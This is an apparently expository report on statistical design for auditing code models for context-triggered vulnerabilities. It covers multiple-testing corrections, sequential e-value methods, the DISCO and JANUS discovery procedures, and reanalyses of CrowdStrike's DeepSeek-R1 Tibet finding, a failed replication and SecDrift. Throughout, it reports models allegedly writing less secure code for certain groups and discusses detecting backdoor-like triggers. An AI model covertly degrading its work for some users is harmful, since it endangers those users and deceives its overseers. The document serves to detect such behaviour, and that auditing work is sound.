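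When auditors have no good reason to prefer one detector or cut-off, they can run every version, take the smallest p-value for each context and correct for having chosen it. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* treats choices of analysis as a multiple-testing problem in this way. Shuffling the condition labels shows how small the smallest p-value tends to be by chance. Different cut-offs on the same judge's scores mostly flag the same programs, so the minP adjustment loses much less power than a Bonferroni correction for each extra version.

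Including all 9,600 comparisons in the family, rather than 120, increases the sample needed under Bonferroni by only about half, to about 1,537 completions per condition. The extra detectors, cut-offs and vulnerability classes use the same completions, so only the additional models require sampling more contexts.

### Testing a group of contexts together

If an auditor suspects that a model treats a whole group of customers worse, one test of the group can be far more powerful than separate tests of its members. Suppose 20 contexts each name a different human rights organisation, and each truly raises the vulnerability rate from 19% to 22%. The auditor has 200 completions for each context and 4,000 for the baseline. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, each context has a 3% chance of being significant, and there is about a 45% chance that at least one is. A single test comparing all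 4,000 context completions with the 4,000 from the baseline has 91% power.

The improvement comes from averaging out the noise in the 20 context samples, but the noise in the baseline remains because all 20 contexts share it. With only 200 baseline completions, the pooled test would have 16% power. The auditor can also compare the suspected group with a group of neutral contexts, such as organisations for gardeners or chess players. The prompts in both groups then name an organisation, so any effect of a longer prompt on the code does not distort the comparison.

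Pooling works badly when only one context in the group has an effect. If one of the 20 contexts raised the rate from 19% to 39% and the others had no effect, the group's average rise would be one percentage point. The pooled test would detect that rise about 20% of the time, whereas the separate test of that context would almost always detect its effect.

An auditor can plan both a pooled test and separate tests for each context. One option is to run the pooled test at the 5% level and test the separate contexts, with Holm's correction, only if the pooled result is significant. The family-wise error rate is still at most 5%. If the group has no effect, the pooled result is significant at most 5% of the time, and if it has one, Holm's correction limits the errors among the separate tests. But if the pooled result is not significant, the auditor cannot report a strong effect in a single context.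 To avoid this, the auditor can divide the 5% in advance, for example with 1% for the pooled test and 4% for the separate ones.

An omnibus test is a broader alternative that checks for any difference among the rates. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) gave language models the same prompts with five different cues about whether the model was being tested, and used one test per model and language to check whether the refusal rate was the same under all five. This approach requires no guess about which contexts will be worse, but it has less power than a pooled comparison when the guess is right. It also does not identify which context is responsible for a difference. In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six real models, the omnibus test was significant (p = 0.0005), but only 3 of the 15 pairwise differences remained significant after Bonferroni correction.

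Auditors have to choose which contexts to pool before they see the results, or they could pool the ones that happened to look worst. Leelar and colleagues found that scrambled text improved the accuracy of database queries by 5.15 points when they pooled all six model configurations, and the improvement remained significant after correction. But they chose this analysis after looking at the data, so they label it post hoc and keep the null result from the 252 tests as their main finding.

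### Why significant rises are too large

When a test has low power, its significant results can greatly exaggerate the true effect. Suppose a context truly raises the rate from 19% to 24%, and the auditor takes 200 completions per condition. A single test at the 5% level detects this 5-point rise 23% of the time, and when it does, the observed rise averages 10.4 points, about twice the true rise.

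Correcting for many tests raises the threshold for significance, which worsens the exaggeration. With a Bonferroni correction for 120 contexts, the observed rise must exceed 14.5 points. The auditor would detect the 5-point rise only 1% of the time, and significant estimates would average 15.9 points, more than three times the true rise. Adequate samples largely remove the exaggeration. With 1,008 completions per condition and a true rise of 8.2 points, significant estimates average about 8.9 points after the same correction.

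Skipping the correction doesn't help either, because an auditor who reports the largest of many observed rises is also picking one that is probably inflated by chance. With 200 completions per condition and 120 harmless contexts, the largest observed rise would average about 7 points. Benjamini and Hochberg cite a review of medical journals which found that reports tended to exaggerate treatment differences because researchers overlooked multiple testing.

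A fresh sample gives an unbiased estimate, provided the auditor reports it whether or not it is significant. The second round of the two-round audit described above provides such an estimate if the auditor does not average its results with those of the first.

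## What changes when the auditor searches for triggers step by step?

The corrections described so far assume that the auditor fixes the list of contexts and the number of completions before sampling, but a search for an unknown trigger rarely works that way. The auditor tries some contexts, looks at the counts, samples more completions where the rate seems high, and writes new contexts similar to the suspicious ones. Each of these choices depends on earlier results, and ordinary p-values don't account for that.

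### Checking results as they come in

Suppose an auditor tests a harmless context at the 5% level, using 100 completions per condition. If the result is not significant, the auditor adds another 100 completions to each condition and tests all 200 per condition together, and so on up to five tests. Each test alone has a 5% chance of a false finding, but the whole procedure produces a false finding if any of the five is significant.

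Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) calculated how quickly the error grows when researchers repeatedly test a medical trial's accumulating results.

| Number of tests | Chance of a false finding at the 5% level | Level per test that restores 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

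Five independent tests would give an error rate of 23% instead of 14%. The rate grows more slowly here because each test reuses the earlier data, but it never stops growing. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on website experiments, notes that it approaches 100% if the sample can grow without limit.

The simplest remedy is to use the significance level in the last column for every test, but the auditor has to decide the number of tests in advance. Pocock applied this remedy to a lymphoma trial with five analyses. The last analysis gave a p-value below 0.05 but not below the required 0.0158, so Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive. Another remedy, the O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, sets a very strict level for early tests and one close to 5% for the last. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that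 these boundaries kept the error rate near its target. With one interim test, they raised the maximum sample from 500 per group to between 502 and 519.

Inventing new contexts causes a different problem. If every new context gets fresh completions and a fresh baseline, each p-value is valid by itself, but an auditor who keeps testing until a result is significant will eventually get one, even if every context is harmless. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding first exceeds 50% at the fourteenth context.

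A limit on the number of tests solves this too. An auditor who decides to test at most 120 contexts can invent them one at a time and test each at 0.05/120. The family-wise error rate stays at or below 5%, regardless of how the auditor came up with each context. But if the search ends after 30 contexts, the auditor has used a significance level four times as strict as necessary.

### Screening first, then confirming

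The two-round audit in the previous section lets the auditor look at the results once, between rounds. A smaller screen reduces the number of samples needed further, but it also lowers power.

Suppose again that one of 120 contexts raises the vulnerability rate from 19% to 27.2%. The auditor takes 250 completions for each context and 250 for the baseline, 30,250 in total. A context passes the screen if its rise is significant in a one-sided test at the 10% level, which requires an observed rise of just under 5 points. The harmful context has about an 81% chance of passing, and about 12 of the 119 harmless ones also pass.

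The second stage then has about 13 contexts, so the Bonferroni level is 0.05/13. Reaching 80% power at that level takes 734 completions per condition, or about 10,300 in total for the 13 contexts and a new baseline. The two stages together require about 40,500 completions. The harmful context has to pass both stages, so the overall power is 0.81 × 0.80, or about 65%.

The next table compares this with other designs for the same problem. "Larger baseline" means that the baseline follows the square-root rule.

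| Design | Total completions | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, equal samples | 122,000 | 80% |
| One stage, larger baseline | 67,000 | 80% |
| Two stages, 250 per context in the screen, equal samples | 40,500 | 65% |
| Two stages, 250 per context in the screen, larger baseline | 40,200 | 76% |

The two-stage design uses a third as many completions as the one-stage design with equal samples, but it misses the harmful context more often. It is still more efficient, because a one-stage design with equal samples would have only about 15% power with 40,500 completions.

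A larger baseline recovers most of the lost power without increasing the audit's budget. It also reduces the chance that an unlucky baseline sample lets 40 or more harmless contexts through the screen, from about 8% to about 0.1%.

The second stage must use fresh completions. The harmless contexts that reach it are the 10% with the largest rises by chance, so if the auditor reused the old completions, each of them would be ten times as likely to show a significant rise as a harmless context chosen at random. Correcting for the 13 tests in the second stage would not account for the earlier selection from 120 contexts.

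Because the second stage uses fresh completions, the auditor can also reword contexts, combine them or add new ones between the stages based on the screen's results, as long as the correction covers every comparison in the second stage. If the claim is about coding tasks in general, the second stage needs new tasks as well.

This freedom lasts for one round. If the second stage finds nothing and the auditor keeps adding stages until one gives a positive result, each with its own 5% error rate, the overall chance of a false positive again rises above 5%.

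### Evidence that can accumulate

E-values suit a search with no fixed end. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis, as small p-values are.

Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain the idea as a bet. A sceptic pays one dollar for a contract whose payout depends on data nobody has seen yet. If the null hypothesis is true, the contract pays at most one dollar on average. A payout of 20 dollars or more can therefore happen at most one time in 20, because otherwise the average would exceed one dollar. An auditor who reports a finding only when the e-value (the payout) reaches 20 has a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

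Suppose the auditor knows that the baseline rate is 19% and bets that a context raises it to 27.2%. Each vulnerable completion multiplies the stake by 0.272/0.19 = 1.43, and each sound one multiplies it by 0.728/0.81 = 0.90. If the context is harmless, the average multiplier is

0.19 × (0.272/0.19) + 0.81 × (0.728/0.81) = 0.272 + 0.728 = 1,

so the bet is fair. If 27 of the first 100 completions are vulnerable, the e-value is 1.43²⁷ × 0.90⁷³, which comes to 6.7 with unrounded multipliers. That is suggestive but well short of 20. The auditor takes another 100, and 29 are vulnerable. The second batch alone has an e-value of 16.9, and the two together have 6.7 × 16.9 ≈ 112.

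The multiplication is valid even though the auditor took the second batch because the first looked promising. If the context is harmless, the running product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. The gambler leaves with one dollar on average under any rule for when to leave, so the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks. P-values can't be multiplied this way, because the product of two independent p-values from a harmless context falls below 0.05 about 20% of the time.

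*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the benefit as a form of safety, because researchers can stop at any time and for any reason. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tested an anytime-valid method on simulated surveys in which nothing had an effect, checking the results after every ten respondents. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives, while the anytime-valid method's rate stayed below 5%.

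An e-value also does not depend on what the auditor intended to do. In Ramdas and Wang's example, eight coin flips give seven heads, ending in five heads in a row. The p-value is 0.035 if the experimenter planned eight flips and 0.078 if the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, but the e-value is the same under either plan. Ramdas and Wang warn, however, that no method can give valid results if someone has removed the unfavourable batches from the data.

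In the example with a known baseline, the e-value reaches 20 after about 160 completions on average if the true rate is 27.2%, although some audits would need several hundred. But the guarantee fails if the assumed baseline is even slightly too low. If the true baseline were 20% instead of 19%, the average e-value of a harmless context would grow to about 14 after 500 completions.

A safer method is to compare each batch with its own fresh baseline sample and convert the resulting p-value into an e-value. One standard conversion is

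e = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where the auditor chooses κ between 0 and 1 beforehand. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5/√p. Batches with p-values of 0.04, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.0625 then have e-values of 2.5, 1, 5 and 2, and their product is 25. The price is lower power in any single test. To reach an e-value of 20 in one batch, the auditor would need a p-value of 0.000625.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, acknowledge that p-values often give more power when their assumptions hold. E-values have an advantage when the investigation continues. A later experimenter can multiply an e-value of 3 by the e-value from the next experiment, but a p-value of 0.1 is hard to reuse.

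Each batch must also be a fair bet given the earlier ones. An auditor who reuses the same few tasks in every batch can break this rule. If a context happens to raise the rate on those tasks but not on others, the same increase recurs in every batch, and the product grows as though each batch were new evidence of a general effect. The auditor should draw new tasks for each batch or limit the claim to the tasks tested.

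### Many contexts at once

The e-BH procedure is the e-value version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For K contexts and a target false discovery rate α, the auditor sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

k × (k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α.

The auditor then reports the k contexts with the largest e-values. With ten contexts and a target of 10%, the thresholds are 100 for the largest e-value, 50 for the second-largest and 33.3 for the third-largest. If the three largest are 140, 45 and 36, the auditor reports all three because the third is above its threshold, even though the second is below 50.

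Wang and Ramdas prove that this works under any dependence between the contexts, such as a shared baseline. If the auditor reports k contexts, each false one adds 1/k to the false share. Every reported e-value is at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most α/K times that context's e-value. The false share is then at most α/K times the sum of the harmless contexts' e-values. There are at most K harmless contexts, each with an average e-value of at most 1, so the false share is at most α on average. Dependence doesn't affect this bound because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the e-values are related.

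This generality makes the procedure conservative. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the procedure's false discovery rate is often far below the target, so it misses real effects it could have detected.

The proof also requires K, the number of contexts, to be fixed. If K depends on the results, the auditor can't treat it as a constant when taking the average. The usual remedy is to replace K with an upper limit chosen beforehand. An auditor who sets the limit at 30 but tests only ten contexts then needs e-values three times as large as with a limit of ten.

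### DISCO

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DISCO, a Google DeepMind method that avoids this limit. One language model proposes behaviours that another model might have, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English, and DISCO uses statistical tests to select which to report. The tasks concerned recipe length, hedging words, the colour of cats and the handedness of people in images, and mirror symmetry. None involved code or inserted vulnerabilities.

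Madras and colleagues first measured how reliable such searches are without statistical control. They tested five methods, including asking the target model to describe its own behaviour and having an "investigator" model choose new prompts using a research log it kept. They checked each reported behaviour with 100 new queries. False discovery rates ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95. On the text tasks, asking the model about itself produced 7.5 reported behaviours per run, of which about one passed the check.

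They then tried a two-stage design with e-values, using half of each method's budget for the search and half to test the proposed behaviours on new queries, followed by e-BH. This lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10% target, but it also reduced true discoveries by 36% on average.

DISCO combines the search and the tests. It works as follows:

1. A language model chooses a behaviour to test, either a new one or one that is still under investigation.
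2. The program sends a batch of 20 to 50 new queries to the target model, depending on the task.
3. A statistical test, fixed when the behaviour was first chosen, gives a p-value for the batch.
4. The program converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into the behaviour's running total.
5. It freezes the behaviour, so that nobody can test it again, once the total reaches 50 or after three batches. It also abandons any behaviour whose total falls below 0.99.
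6. When the budget runs out, the program applies e-BH, using the number of behaviours that it actually tested.

The last step would normally invalidate the proof. To prevent this, DISCO shows the model that chooses what to test only whether each running total is low, in the middle or high, and never the target model's answers. A harmless behaviour's results can then affect how many behaviours the choosing model goes on to test only through these categories, and simulation shows how large a harmless behaviour's e-value tends to be within each one. A harmless behaviour can still reach 50 by luck, a risk that Madras and colleagues put at about 3% per run on average.

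With a target false discovery rate of 10% for both methods, DISCO made 7.11 true discoveries per run on text tasks, against 4.39 for a similar search with a fixed upper limit. On image tasks, it made 6.92, against 4.11. DISCO's measured false discovery rate was about 1% or less. Another version let the chooser see the exact e-values and the answers, in exchange for a different guarantee. On the text tasks, this version made 5.28 true discoveries, while the version with hidden answers made 8.94, so hiding the answers did not harm the search there.

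On the symmetry task, however, DISCO found about one true behaviour per run, no more than the search with a fixed limit. A simpler rule reported any behaviour whose e-value reached a fixed threshold. It made 7.86 true discoveries on the text tasks, more than DISCO, but it does not guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate.

An auditor using these settings could not detect a modest rise in vulnerabilities. Three batches of 30 give 90 completions per context, so a budget of 900 completions would cover ten contexts. Under the basic e-BH rule, a lone finding among ten needs an e-value of about 100, though DISCO uses a refinement that lowers this somewhat. A true rise from 19% to 27.2% would typically produce an e-value of about 6, even if the baseline were known exactly. A backdoor with an activation rate near 100% would stand out in the first batch if the chooser picked a context containing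 the trigger. For smaller effects, the auditor would need batches of several hundred completions.

### Decoys and a held-out check

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes JANUS, which begins with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of test questions, such as whether a question is long. For each property, JANUS compares a model's error rate on questions with and without it. Half of the questions form a discovery set, and the other half stay hidden for a later check.

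To see how large a difference chance can produce, JANUS shuffles the yes-or-no labels among the discovery questions. A shuffled property, or decoy, has no real connection with the errors. Suppose six of ten real properties and eight of 200 decoys show a difference of at least 25 points. Since 4% of decoys pass this threshold, we would expect about 0.4 of the ten real properties to pass by luck. The estimated share of false findings among the six that passed is 0.4/6, or about 7%. JANUS chooses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most 10%.

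JANUS then tests the remaining properties on the held-out questions, and reports a property only if the difference there has the same direction and is at least 10 points. In one analysis of LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, 20 of 34 properties showed a difference of at least 10 points in the discovery set, but only one exceeded the 95th percentile of the decoys. JANUS rejected that property because its difference fell from 36 points in the discovery set to 5 in the held-out set.

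Repantis and colleagues tested the procedure on Claude Haiku 4.5's errors in document lookup and question answering, again not on code. They measured false reports by shuffling the errors so that no property had a real effect. They measured power on simulated data of the same size as each audit, in which one property raised the error rate above a base of 40%.

| Audit | False reports, JANUS | False reports, Benjamini-Hochberg | Power for a 10-point difference | Difference needed for about 80% power |
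|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled lookup task | 3.3% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 2.6% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 46–47 points |

The columns for false reports give the chance of at least one false report after both methods go through the same held-out check. JANUS did worse than Benjamini-Hochberg in all three audits, partly because it used few decoys. With only 100 decoys, sometimes a real property exceeds a threshold by chance and no decoy does, so the estimated false share is zero. In a separate simulation, increasing the number of decoys to 1,000 reduced false reports on LongBench v2 from 8.4% to 3.7%.

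On the real data, both methods confirmed the same six properties in the controlled task and none in the other two sets. Repantis and colleagues do not claim that decoys beat standard tests, and JANUS has no guaranteed false discovery rate. Benjamini-Hochberg may also lose its guarantee when a held-out check is added, because the check changes which findings remain. A vulnerability auditor who can shuffle condition labels within tasks already has valid p-values and gains little from decoys.

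The low power comes mostly from the small samples. The controlled audit had 160 questions, and even a single uncorrected test on all of them would detect a 10-point difference only about a quarter of the time. But the held-out check's 10-point minimum also limits power, and more data cannot fix that. If the true difference is exactly 10 points, the observed difference falls below the minimum about half the time, even in a large sample. If the true rise is 8.2 points, a larger held-out sample makes a report less likely, because the observed rise tends to be closer to 8.2 and therefore below the minimum. An auditor who copies this check should set the minimum well below the smallest rise that matters, or replace it with a significance test on the held-out completions.

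## What do the published tests show once power and multiplicity are counted?

CrowdStrike's audit of DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known evidence that a code model writes less safe programs for some customers. An attempt to replicate it found no difference, and the SecDrift study found none between industries. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the three studies measured different things and each would usually have missed a 5-point rise in any single context.

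### CrowdStrike's Tibet result

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories, such as web development and cryptography. It put the context in the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request. The prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and could continue with a type of organisation, a place or group, or both. CrowdStrike tested 121 wordings, including one that added nothing, and sent each task five times under each wording, for a total of 250 completions per wording and 30,250 per model.

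With no context added to the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's completions were vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, which is exactly 68 of 250. CrowdStrike reports that several wordings produced statistically significant differences, and mentions Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. It does not name the test, give any p-values or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. Tibet is the only one of the 120 contexts for which that report gives a rate.

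Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked an especially bad case, and assumed that the result for Tibet without the industrial control system was less striking. CrowdStrike's own summary also suggests this. It describes an increase of "up to 50%" for topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, and the Tibet result is a relative increase of 43%, so it was probably the largest rise among those topics, or close to it.

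The published rates are enough to calculate a p-value. If the context had no effect, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.231 × 0.769/250), or 3.8 points. The observed rise is 2.2 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. With 120 contexts, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0004.

Even if the baseline rate were known to be exactly 19%, the p-value would be about 0.001, still above the threshold. If all 120 contexts were harmless, there would be about a 25% chance that at least one showed a rise of 8.2 points or more over a baseline of 250 completions.

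The comparison with the plain baseline also changes two things at once, because the prompt adds both an industrial control system and Tibet. Earlier CrowdStrike figures, which the *Washington Post* reported in September 2025, help separate them. *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* (midian182) reports that 22.8% of answers contained flaws when the request was for industrial control software and named no group or place. If these figures come from the same experiment, adding Tibet accounts for only 4.4 percentage points of the rise.

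| Comparison for the 27.2% rate | Rise | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added, 250 completions | 8.2 points | 0.03 |
| Nothing added, rate known exactly | 8.2 points | 0.001 |
| Industrial control system, no place named | 4.4 points | 0.26 |

The audit was too small to test contexts one at a time. With 250 completions per condition, a single test at the 5% level has about 59% power to detect a rise from 19% to 27.2%. After a Bonferroni correction for 120 contexts, the power is 9%. The minimum detectable rise is 10.7 points for a single test and 17.4 points after correction.

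All of these figures are based on treating completions as independent, although each task appears five times in both conditions. For a claim about these 50 tasks only, that assumption probably makes the p-values too high. If the correlation between completions of the same task were above about 0.62, the 8.2-point rise would pass the Bonferroni threshold. This is quite possible, since the correlation was about 0.76 for SecDrift's tasks. CrowdStrike could make it possible to check this by publishing the number of vulnerable completions for each task.

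### Stronger evidence in the same data

CrowdStrike's general claim may have better support than its main example. The general claim covers mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet, so a test could pool all the wordings that name the same place or group. This would give far more power than testing each wording separately.

The published list of wordings suggests how large such a test could be. It has 13 named organisations, 12 general settings (such as "for a healthcare provider", and counting no setting as one) and 9 geopolitical options (also counting none as one). CrowdStrike does not describe how it combined these, but it probably paired each general setting with each geopolitical option and used each named organisation alone, since 12 × 9 + 13 gives the total of 121 wordings. Pairing all 25 organisations and settings with the 9 options would give 225.

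If it is right, each geopolitical option has 12 × 250 = 3,000 completions. An auditor could compare the 3,000 that mention Tibet with the 3,000 that have the same general settings but no place or group. After a Bonferroni correction for eight such comparisons, the minimum detectable rise from 19% would be 3.8 percentage points. The test would detect a rise of 4.4 points 92% of the time, compared with 22% for a single wording without correction.

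The pooled test would still cover only 50 tasks, each repeated 60 times per option. If the rise varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, the minimum detectable rise for coding tasks in general would be about 4.5 points, even before correction for multiple comparisons.

One of the September figures is also stronger than the Tibet result. When the industrial control software was for the Islamic State, 42.1% of answers contained flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. A sample of 250 completions can't produce that rate, because it allows only multiples of 0.4%, so CrowdStrike may have left out refusals. DeepSeek refused 61% of Islamic State requests. If it refused the same share here, about 97 programs remained, and the p-value against the 22.8% rate is about 0.0003, just below the Bonferroni threshold.

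This is reasonable evidence that the wording of the prompt changed the code DeepSeek-R1 returned. It is weaker evidence of worse coding, because refusals may have removed the safer tasks. We also can't learn much from it about topics that are sensitive mainly in China, since many other countries ban the Islamic State too.

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and reports that the findings largely carried over, often with more extreme biases. The smaller model's completions were sampled separately, so chance would be an unlikely explanation if the same contexts had the highest rates in both models. But CrowdStrike gives no rates for the smaller model.

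In a follow-up, CrowdStrike used a prompt containing several Uyghur-related triggers to ask DeepSeek-R1 for a complete web application. Every version had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords with weak protection or none. Requests for a football fan club's website produced less serious flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't report how many applications it generated for either prompt or how many of the fan club's sites stored passwords badly, so readers cannot test the difference.

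### The unsuccessful replication

Kroiz and Singh, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, made four attempts to reproduce the effect. They first followed CrowdStrike's method with two of its triggers and a control, using 20 tasks and five completions of each. A language model scored the code from 1 to 5. They then replaced the scores with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code was vulnerable to a particular attack. Neither version showed a noticeable difference between the triggers and the control.

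With 100 completions per condition and a baseline of 19%, the first test had only about 28% power to detect CrowdStrike's 8.2-point rise. Even if the observed rates had been identical, the 95% margin of error on the difference would have been about 11 points either way.

But the replication counted any score of 3 or more as vulnerable, and its baseline was 85%, not 19%. One reader of the post suspected that the tasks were too hard or the judge was raising false alarms, then looked at the code and agreed that most of it was insecure. CrowdStrike doesn't report the cut-off it used, but it describes the 27.2% as code with "severe" vulnerabilities. If it counted only scores of 4 or 5, a trigger that turned moderate flaws into severe ones would raise CrowdStrike's rate and leave the replication's unchanged.

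A high baseline also limits how much the rate can rise. From 85%, a relative increase of 43% would take it above 100%. If a trigger multiplied the odds of a vulnerability by the same factor as in CrowdStrike's result, the rate would rise from 85% to about 90%. The replication had about 19% power to detect that increase.

The fourth attempt used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests from Meta and CrowdStrike that uses a static analyser to grade code, and again found no noticeable difference. If each condition had all 282 samples and the baseline vulnerability rate was 19%, a perfect detector would have given the test about 64% power to detect an 8.2-percentage-point rise. If the analyser caught only 40% of vulnerable programs and raised no false alarms, the power was about 27%.

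In the remaining attempt, Kroiz and Singh tested whether the triggers made DeepSeek worse at programming in general. It solved the problems normally, even when they made the prompts much more hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. One set of prompts described a company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology, and DeepSeek began to refuse only when they added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

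That result is harder to attribute to low power, because CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, a rate that a few dozen requests would reveal. Kroiz and Singh used different tasks, modelled on repairs to existing software, but the contrast suggests that the model was responding to something in CrowdStrike's setup that the replication did not reproduce. Kroiz and Singh warn that their result may be due to their approach, because CrowdStrike left out many details and they had no background in security.

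A replication needs to be much larger than CrowdStrike's test. Detecting the full 8.2-point rise from adding Tibet to the industrial control prompt takes 414 completions per condition. That may be too few, because a rise had to exceed 7.4 points to be significant in CrowdStrike's single comparisons, so the observed rise may overstate the true effect. If the true effect is 4.4 points, detecting it takes about 1,520 completions per condition.

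### SecDrift's comparison of industries

For SecDrift, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran wrote nine Python tasks, each for a different type of vulnerability, and adapted them to eight sectors that the US government considers critical infrastructure, including healthcare, defence and nuclear power. For example, a request to search a database became a request to look up nuclear plant components for maintenance planning. A "matched" version of each prompt changed only the terminology. They sent every prompt to seven models five times, making 5,355 requests. Six of the models returned code.

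The static analysers flagged 14.0% of 235 baseline programs, 13.2% of 1,958 matched programs and 11.4% of 1,959 industry programs. The difference between baseline and industry was not significant (p = 0.24). Flagged rates in the eight sectors ranged from 9.4% for emergency services to 13.5% for nuclear power. All were below the baseline, but none of the differences was significant even before correction for multiple comparisons (smallest p = 0.12).

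Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran then wrote placebo prompts for two ordinary sectors, online shopping and online education, in the same style as the industry prompts. The analysers flagged 10.5% of the programs generated from these prompts, close to the 11.4% for critical infrastructure (p = 0.63). If critical sectors had a special effect, the placebo rate should have been closer to the baseline.

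Tests that compared programs within each task gave a different result. A regression with a term for each task gave a p-value of 0.014 for the fall between baseline and industry prompts, and shuffling the condition labels within tasks gave 0.044. The flagged rates for each task explain the difference.

| Task | Baseline | Critical sectors | Placebo sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading saved data | 100% | 88.3% | 86.0% |
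| Reading files | 16% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Running system commands | 16% | 19.5% | 16.0% |
| Six other tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fall on two tasks is hard to see in the pooled test because that test treats the huge differences between tasks as noise. Both results can be correct, because the industry prompts lowered the flagged rate on some of these nine tasks, but nine tasks are too few to show that they would do so on others. If each task's change counts as a single observation, the average fall is 2.5 points, with a p-value of about 0.25.

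Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran call the overall fall in the flagged rate a composition artifact because it disappears when they exclude the two tasks whose rates fell. That argument is weak on its own, since removing the tasks that show an effect will usually remove the effect. The six tasks without flags could only make the average fall smaller. On the other three, the average flagged rate fell from 44% to 36%.

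A better explanation is that the industry prompts changed the tasks. They left out the function definition and worked example that every baseline prompt had. They also expanded the data-loading task from one file format to several and specified a fixed directory in the file-reading task. The placebo prompts made the same changes and had similar rates. All the flags on the file-reading task came from the analyser Bandit's rule against hard-coded temporary directories, so a prompt that specifies another directory could lower the count without making the code safer.

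The matched prompts kept the tasks the same, so they best isolate the effect of terminology. Averaged over all sectors and models, their flagged rate was 0.8 percentage points below the baseline (p = 0.76). If completions are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5.5 points below the baseline to about 4 points above it.

### What SecDrift could have detected

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran argue that low power alone does not explain their result for the eight sectors, because the study could have detected an effect of about 9 percentage points. They calculated this with Cohen's h, which measures the distance between two rates after transforming each rate p into 2 × arcsin(√p). With about 240 programs per sector and a correction for eight comparisons, the minimum detectable h at 80% power is 0.33.

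Starting from 14.0%, an h of 0.33 is a fall to 4.7% or a rise to 27.2%. The 9-point figure therefore applies only to falls. An auditor looking for inserted vulnerabilities needs the minimum for a rise, which is about 13 points.

The data do exclude rises of 9 points, but for a different reason. Every observed sector rate was below the baseline, so the confidence intervals don't extend far above it. If completions are independent, the upper limit of the rise after correction is about 8 points even for nuclear power, the sector with the highest rate.

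That limit applies to the average over six models, and averaging could hide a fault in one of them. Each of the five models that always returned code contributed 45 of the roughly 245 programs in a sector. If only one of these five were affected, its flagged rate would have to rise by about 70 percentage points to raise the pooled rate by 13.

The study also gives separate rates for each model and sector. Among the five models that always returned code, the largest rise was for Llama 3.3 on nuclear prompts, from 16% to 22%, or from about 7 to about 10 of 45 programs. A rise that small could easily be due to chance. But with 45 programs per condition, a comparison can reliably detect only rises of about 25 points or more, even before correcting for multiple comparisons, so the separate rates rule out only large increases.

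SecDrift neither confirms nor contradicts CrowdStrike's finding. None of its prompts mentioned Tibet, Falun Gong or any other topic that CrowdStrike considered politically sensitive. It did include DeepSeek-R1, but that model returned only 10 baseline programs.

### Tests of other and newer models

Since CrowdStrike's report, other researchers have tested different contexts and models. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) studies how a user's stated identity affects a model's code. It reports 916 security issues in 16,117 programs from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, with 34 to 71 issues per persona and 48 for the neutral baseline. It finds no systematic pattern in either this model or Google's Gemini 2.5.

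The counts for GPT-OSS-120B are consistent with that conclusion. If every persona had the same number of programs and the issues were independent, the difference between 71 and 48 would have a p-value of about 0.035. The 916 issues must have come from at least 13 conditions, since none had more than 71, so the largest difference would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction. The test was not very sensitive, though. A persona would have needed about 80 issues, two-thirds more than the baseline, for 80% power in a single comparison.

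In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four newer Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) concludes that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the US government. The vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose the most, by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 also rose, one by 5% and the other by 20%. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

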